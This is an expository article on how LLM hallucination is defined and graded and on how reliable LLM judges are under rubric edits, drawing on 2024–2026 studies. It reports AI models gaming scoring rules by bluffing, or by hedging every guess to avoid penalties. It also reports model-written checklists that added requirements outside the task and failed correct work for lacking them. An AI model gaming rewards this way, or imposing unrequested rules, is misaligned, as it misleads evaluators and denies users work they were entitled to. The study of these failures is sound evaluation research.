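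Two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences this way. They found 74% supported, about 15% unfaithful, 9% out-dependent, and under 1% ambiguous, meaning that the right label depended on how the sentence was read. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5's hallucination rate therefore ranges from 6% to 22%, depending on how many of that second group the grader counts as hallucinations.

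Ding and colleagues' definitions are clearer than FaithBench's but stricter about inference. Ding and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if the document logically implies it. "No machine coffee on Wednesday" would be "fabricated", because somebody might fix the machine on Tuesday. They also assume that the document never conflicts with outside knowledge, so they have no label for an accurate summary of a false source.

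### A single definition with settings

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover all these cases with one definition. An evaluator first specifies what counts as true (the "reference world"), which part of it the model could see, and which source wins in a conflict. These settings fix a function T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown. If x is the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in the output, then:

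y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination when checked against the passage but correct when checked against the real world.

The definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, so it misses inventions that nobody can check. In another of the paper's examples, a model says that Freedonia, the imaginary country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million. Liu and colleagues label that claim "unknown". "9 a.m." would get the same label because the note doesn't give the hour, so the check would pass the claim it was meant to catch. The definition also excludes unjustified confidence, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate problem of incentives.

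They acknowledge that evaluators still have to choose the settings and decide what counts as a claim. So the definition works best as a form to fill in. A completed version for the coffee notice, with a rule for unknowns, might read:

> Compare the notice only with the manager's note, and follow the note if it conflicts with anything else you know. Apart from the joke, a detail is an error if it is neither stated in the note nor safely inferred from it, even if it is true.

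"9 a.m." now fails, while the inference about Wednesday and the mistaken "Thursday" both pass. "Safe conclusion" still has borderline cases, but the grader no longer has to guess what to compare the notice with.

### Grading one claim at a time

With the reference settled, a grader splits the output into claims, decides which of them need support, checks those, and combines the results. For the coffee notice, the first three steps look like this:

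| Claim in the notice | Needs support? | Supported by the note? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has resigned, citing burnout | No, it is the joke | |
| The machine is out of use | Yes | Yes |
| A technician is coming | Yes | Yes |
| The visit is on Thursday | Yes | Yes |
| The visit is at 9 a.m. | Yes | No |
| Please be kind to one another | No, it is a request | |

The note supports three of the four claims that need it, or 75%. A grader who treated the technician, the day and the hour as a single claim would find support for one claim out of two, or 50%. Percentages aren't comparable when graders divide the notice into claims differently. If a single unsupported claim is enough to fail the notice, the notice fails under both divisions.

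Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error in how they are connected. Another summary from Ding and colleagues' data says the golfer Camilo Villegas scored two holes-in-one, "tying the record". He did score two, but the record tied that day was for five holes-in-one by all the players together. A grader who checks "Villegas scored two" and "a record was tied" separately will pass both. Claims need to keep their connections when they are split. They also need to keep their hedges, and Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true".

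Models have become much better at the checking step. On FaithBench, detectors from 2024 had a balanced accuracy of 45% to 58%. That measure averages the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones caught, so guessing gets about 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Judges still have trouble with background information that they share with the writer. In Ding and colleagues' tests, judges mostly classified out-dependent sentences as supported, perhaps because a model that has background information about green jackets misses that the article never explained them.

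When sources conflict, a grader's verdict depends on which source they check first, unless the rubric has a label for such cases. *AraHalluEval* (2025), an evaluation of Arabic models, added one for answers that annotators couldn't confidently verify because sources disagreed.

### Why long replies fail more often

The combining rule matters more here than for humour or tone, because the criterion covers every claim in the reply. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that all n claims are right is:

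P(no errors) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 2% per claim, a reply with 10 claims is entirely correct 82% of the time. At the same error rate, a reply with 30 claims is entirely correct about 55% of the time (0.98^30), and one with 100 claims 13% of the time.

Errors aren't independent in practice. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, the employer and the prize wrong together. If claims were right or wrong together in groups of three, 30 claims would behave like 10 independent ones, and 82% of replies would be free of errors at the same error rate of 2% per claim. The formula shows that such grouping raises the share of error-free replies, but an evaluator has to measure by how much.

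Failing any reply that contains an error gives models a reason to write less. That may suit an office notice, but it is a poor way to compare a model that writes one paragraph with another that writes three pages. Scoring the share of correct claims removes the penalty for length, but it lets a model dilute one dangerous error with twenty safe remarks. Reporting both scores and the number of claims lets readers see what happened. Asking for shorter answers isn't a reliable fix either, because Giskard found with its Phare benchmark that brevity can make models less accurate.

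### Credit for not answering

A model can avoid false claims by answering nothing, so a rubric also needs a rule for scoring unanswered questions. Suppose two models get the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Model B answers only 50, 45 correctly and 5 wrongly. Model A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 45%, but makes 40 errors to Model B's 5.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring favours A and so teaches models to bluff. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to score answers accordingly: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can expect:

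p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.)

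The threshold decides which model wins:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

A scores highest only if the threshold is below 0.3. At a threshold of 0.9, B gets the same score as a model that never answers, because exactly 90% of B's answers are right.

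Choosing t requires a judgment about harm, which no calculation can replace. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They recommend "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question so that the model can guess when errors are not penalised and abstain when they are. The paper also gives a real example of the contrast between A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered nearly everything and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the prompt included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

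Developers use the same kind of penalty as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one confidence threshold, so a model that has learned when to decline to answer in a quiz may answer too readily in a hospital.

A grader must also be able to recognise an abstention. "There isn't enough information to answer this" makes a claim about the question, which may be false, even though it sounds like an abstention. The judge's instructions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore separate "unanswerable" from "abstain" and "answer". The grader also needs a rule for hedged answers such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was March". If these count as abstentions, a model can avoid every penalty for a wrong answer by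 hedging all its guesses.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The testing company Artificial Analysis applies a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model abstains a times:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

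hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the proportion of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It is easy to misread because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Model A never abstains, so its rate is 40/40, or 100%, even though most of its answers are right. Model B's rate is 5/55, or 9%.

When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 and one version of GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy and the highest index score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models had an index score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

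Scores have risen a long way since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. By the 2025 formula, that means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or more than half of those it failed to get right. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is close behind at 8%, which shows that it rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but not that it knows more than Claude.

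For this reason a hallucination rate needs an accuracy figure beside it. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, the company's overall ranking in November 2026 gave 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination. With those weights, Model B would earn about 9 points and Model A 6. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the reference descriptions in 38.8% of answers, but Llama abstained more, so its hallucination rate was 30%, compared with Gemma's 59%. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained too much, each declining about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that can't answer should at least explain where the user could look.

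The penalty can be harsher when the output is work that somebody will rely on. In its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains one material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Because the hallucination must be material, a misspelt street name is not penalised as heavily as an invented precedent, but the grader has to decide which errors matter.

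### Ten checks that failed faithful answers

A rubric can state all of this carefully and still be stricter than the people whose judgment it should reproduce. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using two human-labelled collections. They took 160 replies from RAGTruth, based on 40 sources. Half the sources were news articles to summarise, and half were questions with passages to answer from. Annotators had found no hallucination in 80 of the replies. They also took 146 summaries of conversations from SummEdits, 73 of them consistent with the source. The inconsistent summaries are often wrong in a word or two. In one example, a woman asks her partner to buy butter and the summary has "unsalted butter".

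Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general yes/no checks for each collection, in order of importance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the outputs with no checks, the first three, the first six or all ten. An output failed if it failed any check.

| Grading method | RAGTruth: faithful passed | RAGTruth: hallucinated caught | SummEdits: consistent passed | SummEdits: inconsistent caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
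| One free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On SummEdits, the extra checks caught some more bad summaries but also rejected some more good ones. On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful replies accepted by 36 points and raised the share of unfaithful replies caught by at most 4 points. Three checks did slightly better there than the free-form verdict, if both rates count equally.

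Three checks caused most of the wrong failures, and the problem was worst among the 40 faithful answers to questions. The sixth check forbade "conclusions, inferences, causal links, or generalizations" that went further than the source directly supports, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40, depending on the run. A check against merging passages into a claim found in none of them failed 15 to 17, and a check against answers that the source doesn't support failed 11 to 14. Answering a question from several passages requires combining them and drawing a conclusion, and the annotators had accepted that.

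One question was why Oracle has two chief executives. According to the passages, the founder, Larry Ellison, stepped down and named Mark Hurd and Safra Catz to share the job. One reply gave this as the reason. The annotators judged it faithful, but it failed the checks on inferences and unsupported answers. Another reply added that the arrangement was meant to ensure a smooth transition and continued growth, which appears nowhere in the passages, and the annotators rejected it. The strict judge's verdict on the first reply has some basis, because Ellison's departure explains why Oracle needed a new chief executive and not why it chose two. But the reply invented nothing, so this weakness belongs under a different criterion.

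When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful replies. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the combining rule, since answering each check separately forces the judge to record a borderline inference that it could overlook when giving one verdict, and a single "no" fails the reply.

Human labels also brought the checklist closer to the annotators' standard. Opus read 48 of the labelled RAGTruth replies and rewrote its checks to target material inventions and explicitly allow "drawing a sensible conclusion that the source clearly points toward". On the other 112 replies, the share of faithful ones that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught fell from 91.1% to 89.3%. A pharmacy that summarises drug leaflets might still prefer the stricter original checks, but it should test them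 against labels from people who share its standard.

The improvement was lost when Opus reviewed the new checklist for gaps and ambiguities without labels. Opus removed the allowance for slips in minor details on the ground that a wrong number is "still unfaithful", and the share of faithful replies that passed fell to 46.4%. On SummEdits, the same kind of review lowered the share from 78.4% to 54.9%. On RAGTruth, the checklist kept nearly all its gains when Opus could only delete or merge checks, with 69.6% of faithful replies passing after two rounds. All the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so other model families might tighten different checks or none.

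## How changes to a rubric change the scores

Withdrawing the allowance for minor slips made the faithfulness checklist pass far fewer good replies. That is as it should be, because the edit changed what the checklist demanded. If Opus had only replaced "inventions" with "made-up details", the results should have stayed the same. A rubric and its judge therefore have to meet two requirements:

- steadiness: scores stay the same when an edit changes only the wording, order or numbering of the rubric;
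- responsiveness: scores change when an edit changes what the rubric asks for, on the outputs that the change affects.

The concision check for the coffee notice is "at most 35 words". Rewording it as "no more than 35 words" should change no verdicts, while changing it to "more than 35 words" should reverse them all. Lowering the limit to 28 words should make the 30-word notice fail, but a 20-word notice should still pass. As with edits to an output, a judge can correctly keep its verdict when a change shouldn't affect it but fail to update it when a change should, or the reverse.

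### Run-to-run noise

Some scores change even when nobody edits the rubric. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models grade the same 100 samples five times with identical instructions. Agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), recent judges' run-to-run disagreement on news summaries ranged from almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5, at a temperature of zero, to about 25% for GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI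 model.

Anyone who rewords a rubric and compares the scores will see this noise mixed in with the effect of the new wording. The remedy is to run the original twice and subtract:

cost of rewording = agreement between two runs with the same wording − agreement between runs with different wordings

*JudgeSense* does this for 25 judges. These are the results for three of them, which rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5:

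| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wording | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 points |

Changing the rubric lowers DeepSeek's agreement the least, but DeepSeek is still the worst of the three judges. It contradicts itself on a third of the summaries even when the rubric stays the same, so its agreement has little room to fall. A judge that scored at random would show no drop. *JudgeSense* therefore draws no conclusions about how steady a judge is on a task if it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

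### Rewording the instructions

The wordings in *JudgeSense* for factual questions include "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges range from Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, to models from 2026 such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and none are from OpenAI. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. The last two drops may be too small to matter in practice once the calculation accounts for the similarity of models from the same company.

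Much of the drop for coherence comes from its five-point scale. When *JudgeSense* merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop shrank to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were not consistently steadier than smaller ones, so using a larger model is not a reliable fix.

Subasic and colleagues found a larger effect with five judges: GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, and three newer open models. Each judge graded with five wordings of the same instructions. The average kappa between wordings was 0.40, compared with 0.89 for identical instructions. Ten people who graded with the same wordings reached a kappa of 0.80, although Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was only 0.63.

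Some of the wordings may have differed slightly in meaning. One pair asks whether a reply is "understandable" and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation can be understandable without being easy, so a judge that answers yes to the first and no to the second may have answered both correctly. Three annotators rated how far the pairs of wordings set the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. But differences in meaning can't be the whole explanation, because people graded with the same wordings and still agreed better.

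*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* takes this objection further. It treats a fully paraphrased or reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation, and checks whether scores stay consistent only when typos, line breaks and synonyms are introduced. This is sensible for studying a fixed rubric, but less helpful to a developer who tidies up the rubric between two versions of a chatbot and then compares their scores. If the new rubric is a new instrument, the developer has to grade the old chatbot's replies again using the new rubric.

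Rewording a rubric changes the scores most when the criterion is subjective. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, the average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer follows from its evidence but 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. When there is a source text, the judge can check the answer against it however the instructions are worded.

### Reordered and paraphrased rubrics in RULERS

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to make judges steadier by having them interpret the rubric only once. Their system, RULERS, works in three stages:

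1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, and the system then reuses that checklist unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and supports its marks with quotations, which a program checks against the text where it can.
3. A formula fitted to 200 human-graded examples converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

The test used three versions of each rubric: the standard form, one with the levels in reverse order, and a paraphrase. The judge GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, graded school essays, summaries and essays by learners of English. Weighted kappa measured how closely the judge's scores agreed with people's.

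Reversing the rubric's order caused the most trouble. It sharply lowered agreement with people for two of the methods compared with RULERS, most of all on the school essays. One of these methods asks the judge for a single overall score, and the other, AutoScore, first extracts the parts of the text that matter to the rubric. The paper's text describes the drops as drastic but gives no figures. RULERS did about as well with the reversed rubric as with the standard one on all three sets, and it agreed with people better than the competing methods did under every version of the rubric.

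RULERS's overall lead is weak evidence for keeping the checklist fixed, because the competing methods had no human-graded examples to fit their scores to. Without this final fitting stage, RULERS's kappa on the school essays fell from 0.73 to 0.26, whereas letting the judge reinterpret the rubric each time lowered it only to 0.70. When Hong and colleagues added the same fitting to the single-score method, it improved on all four of their datasets but stayed behind RULERS.

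The test also doesn't directly measure steadiness as defined here. A judge's agreement with people can stay at 0.7 while many essays swap scores, if the new errors are about as large as the old ones. Using a fixed checklist also still requires interpreting the rubric, because a model has to write the checklist. When GPT-4o wrote three checklists for the same essay rubric, each had 20 items, but the mix of evidence they required varied. A fixed checklist ensures that all the essays are scored using the same reading of the rubric, which helps in comparing them even if that reading is wrong.

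### Reversing the numbers

A rubric's author can also keep every description and change only the numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, turned "5 = Excellent" into "1 = Excellent" and reversed the other levels to match. They then converted each new score back by subtracting it from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same result. Seven judges graded material from five benchmarks, and the table has four of them on news summaries:

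| Judge | Released | Agreement, same scale twice | Agreement, reversed scale | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 86.2% | 81.9% | about 4 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 each kept about 81% of their scores after the reversal, but the repeated run shows that their changes had different causes. Gemma's scores almost never change when the same run is repeated, so nearly all its changes come from the reversal, while most of GPT-5.4's are noise. Across all seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal's effect was above zero in 34 of 35 tests and above two points in 30.

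If a judge keeps giving decent summaries a 4 after the meaning of 4 has changed, it is treating 4 as a good score and overlooking the description beside it. The simplest precaution, as with the verbosity scale, is to make high numbers mean good work. If the scores are important, the rubric's author can also grade in both directions and average the results. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, usually by a small amount, but it requires twice as many gradings.

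### Reversing the criterion

Reversing a rubric criterion should change the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They kept each conversation and reply fixed and used a small Mistral model to turn a criterion into its opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Google's Gemma wrote the reply and 32.2% when Meta's Llama did.

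Random guessing would reverse half of the verdicts. These figures are too low for that, so the judge mostly gave the same verdict each time.

A perfectly responsive judge might still score below 100%, however, because a reply can fail both a criterion and its reversal. Suppose the criterion is "tells the patient to take the tablet with food". If the reversal is "does not tell the patient to take it with food", exactly one of the two is true of any reply. But if the reversal is "tells the patient to take it on an empty stomach", a reply that never mentions food should fail both. If Mistral wrote some reversals of the second kind, some of the judge's repeated verdicts were correct. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but still counted every repeated verdict as a failure.

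Their other experiment avoids the problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the reply. Mistral wrote one reply to meet the criterion and one to violate it, so a judge should pass the first and fail the second. Qwen's verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Mistral may not always have followed its instructions, but it would have had to fail very often to explain such a low rate.

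Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the reply. It did better than chance, scoring above 0.8 out of 1 in some tests. Part of this is expected, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and knowing which ones are harder is enough to make good guesses. The results of the reversal tests are more worrying because those tests hold that difficulty constant or should reverse it.

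All of these results come from one judge, a seven-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem is not a limit of the model's capacity, but they would have needed to test a stronger judge to know that.

### Fuller instructions

Adding detail to a rubric is a milder change than reversing a criterion. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) measured how added detail affected the judges of the time, using 34 criteria from eight sets of human-rated texts. Each judge received a request to rate general quality, the name of the criterion, or the full rubric, which defined the criterion and described every score. The figures are average correlations with human ratings.

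| Judge | General quality | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo the definition and anchors for "coherence" added almost nothing to giving it the word alone. Either the model didn't use them or they repeated what it had already learned. Murugadoss and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for GPT-4, and the results for different kinds of text support it. The full rubric helped most with two collections of stories, where the average correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and from 0.27 to 0.34, and it also helped with step-by-step reasoning. For the other five sets, it changed the correlation by less than 0.02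 in either direction. One of the story rubrics defines "logicality" as how far the story obeys common sense, which few readers would guess from the name. A definition is probably worth including when the author uses a familiar word in an unusual sense.

By 2026 judges were much stronger, but more detailed rubrics still didn't reliably make them agree more with people. Han and Kim used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had Opus clarify them, adding examples where possible. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069. Clarifying the same number of other clauses had little effect, so choosing the disputed ones helped. But agreement with the experts who had rated the summaries didn't improve (it changed by −0.007, well within the margin of error). On medical replies and chat, neither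 kind of agreement clearly improved.

A clearer rubric can lead judges to agree on an interpretation that the human raters never had in mind. The type of detail also seems to matter. Han and Kim cite 2026 work by Huynh and colleagues, who found that representative examples and added context tended to improve agreement with people, while greater complexity reduced it.

### Strictness in the security reports

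The clearest evidence that judges do respond to a rubric's content comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose faithfulness checklists rejected so many good answers. In their main experiment, an AI agent inspects a company's cloud accounts and reports the security problems. The accounts were synthetic, so the researchers knew every problem in them. They prepared 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones, which missed a problem, included a false one, attributed one to the wrong account or exaggerated the damage.

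One of the researchers wrote six yes/no checks for each of the 12 sets of accounts, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then applied each set of checks in three layouts. These are the shares of correct reports that passed:

| Checks | Yes/no checklist | One paragraph, one verdict | Each check scored 1–5, pass at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Model-written | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

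Both checklists caught every flawed report in every layout. Switching the judge between Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also made little difference. Across the three judges, the hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, while the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%.

The model-written checks were strict because they included requirements that weren't part of the task. One check required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access, although the agent's job was to find problems, not fix them. The judges followed the rubric and failed the report for omitting this advice.

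The comparison between human and model authors is unfair because the researcher knew which problems the accounts contained and what a correct report had to include, while Opus had only an inventory of the accounts. A person with the same inventory might also have asked for advice. The hand-written checks also had a gap. When the researchers later added a real security risk that the author hadn't planned for, the checks passed every report that left it out.

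Without a rubric, the judges were lenient. All three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a problem. Haiku passed 83.3% of those reports and Opus 75%.

The choice of judge did matter with a looser rubric. Asgari and colleagues also tried a general 1-to-5 scale for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, with only a 5 counting as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The scale didn't specify how good a report had to be to earn a 5, and the models applied different standards. Lowering the pass mark wouldn't have solved this. With a pass mark of 3, Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports that had missed a problem, and with a pass mark of 4 it passed 58.3%. It rejected all of them only when the pass mark was 5, which also made it reject nearly half of the correct reports.

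### Ten reasonable checks

A checklist can reject most good outputs even if each check looks reasonable. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, independently of the others, only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of good outputs pass all ten. An author testing one of these checks on 20 good outputs would expect only one wrong failure, which is easy to dismiss. In practice, different checks may wrongly fail the same outputs, but Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the individual pass rates predicted the combined pass rate to within two points for 12 versions of their checklists.

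Allowing one failed check raises the overall pass rate for good outputs from 60% to 91%, because the probability that a good output fails exactly one of the ten checks is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9, or about 0.32. When Asgari and colleagues made this change to another set of model-written checks, the number of correct reports that passed rose from 2 of 36 (5.6%) to 25 (69.4%). The 23 additional reports had each failed only one check.

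Allowing one failed check means that a bad output that fails only one check will now pass. The lamp shop could allow a failure on a minor check but not on the check for insults, or it could delete the checks that good replies keep failing.

A developer might expect a test against labelled outputs to expose a checklist that fails nearly everything. It may not, because people often build such tests by planting errors, so most of the outputs are flawed. Take 100 reports, of which 90 are flawed, and apply the rates that Asgari and colleagues measured on a larger set containing some of the unplanned risks:

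| Checks | Flawed reports caught | Correct reports passed | Accuracy, 90% flawed | Accuracy, 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 83.3% | 97.2% | 85% | 90% |
| Model-written | 98.6% | 5.6% | 89% | 52% |
| Fail everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

On the mostly flawed set, the model-written checks score higher than the hand-written ones, and a rubric that fails every report scores higher than both. The set has only ten correct reports, so rejecting nearly all of them hardly lowers the total. Reporting the first two columns separately or averaging them solves the problem.

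### When the ranking changes

If a stricter rubric lowers every model's pass rate by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same. The lower pass rates matter to a shop deciding whether a reply is fit to send, but not to a developer choosing between two models.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates changes of this kind by making judges harsher, more generous or more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, while keeping the outputs in the same order. The ranking of the models that wrote the outputs can still change. Suppose model A's two replies score 4 and 4, and model B's score 5 and 2, so A leads by an average of 4 to 3.5. A harsher rubric keeps the 5 but lowers the 4s to 2 and the 2 to 1. The replies are still in the same order, but B now leads by 3 to 2. Passing only replies that score 5 also puts B ahead, since half of its replies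 pass and none of A's do.

A change can also affect one model's scores more than another's. If one agent usually adds advice to its security reports and another doesn't, introducing a check that requires advice will favour the first, even if both find the same problems.

Rewording can reorder models as well. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with five wordings of the judge's instructions and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

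| Task | Average tau between wordings | Alternative wordings that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Conversation on general topics | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Conversation in character | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| News summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Answers to factual questions | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

The bottom row is surprising because Subasic and colleagues found that individual scores for factual answers were among the steadiest. For open-ended conversation, individual scores were much less steady, but the ranking held. The most likely explanation is that the four models answered factual questions about equally well, so a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them. With only 100 samples per task, chance could easily have reordered them too. Bunched scores, like those on the humour scales, create the same risk because they leave little distance between the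 models.

Reversing the numbers had mixed effects too. On a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task, Kim and colleagues found that five of their seven judges ranked the models identically in both directions, while GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a tau of only 0.29. On news summaries, every judge's ranking changed at least slightly, though some of that change is run-to-run noise.

A developer can therefore rank the models under two or three wordings and trust only the differences that appear under all of them. Averaging the scores from five wordings also raised their correlation with human ratings on three datasets, from between 0.42 and 0.49 with the default wording to between 0.54 and 0.55. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare this with running one wording five times, so some of the improvement may come from repetition.

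### Obedient and insensitive judges

The Claude judges failed correct reports for lacking advice that only the rubric had asked for, while Qwen kept most of its verdicts when the criterion was reversed. These findings don't conflict, because each is about particular models rather than judges in general. The Claude judges are large commercial models from 2026, and Qwen is a small open model from 2024.

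The edits also differed. A new check gives the judge a separate question, which it can answer by looking for the advice in the report. A reversed criterion keeps the topic and most of the words, so a judge that reacts to the topic, or to how good the reply seems overall, will give the same verdict as before. GPT-4o-mini's tendency to give high numbers seems similar.

Small, older judges may change their verdicts after harmless rewording yet keep most of them when the criterion is reversed. In *JudgeSense*, rewording a factual question changed 11.6% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts, not far below the 16.8% that Qwen changed when the criterion was reversed. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but a complete reversal should have a much larger effect than a harmless edit.

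Some newer models still have this problem. Gemma 4's scores changed much less than GPT-5.4's, though both models came out in 2026. In *JudgeSense*, a recent Gemini model was the most consistent of the 16 judges with usable results on every task, while Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least consistent.

Asgari and colleagues' finding that the judge hardly matters is limited to three models from one family and to checks with fairly definite answers. Even those models disagreed widely about what deserved a 5. The choice of judge and the wording of the rubric should both matter more for qualities such as humour and tone, where a rubric leaves more to the judge.

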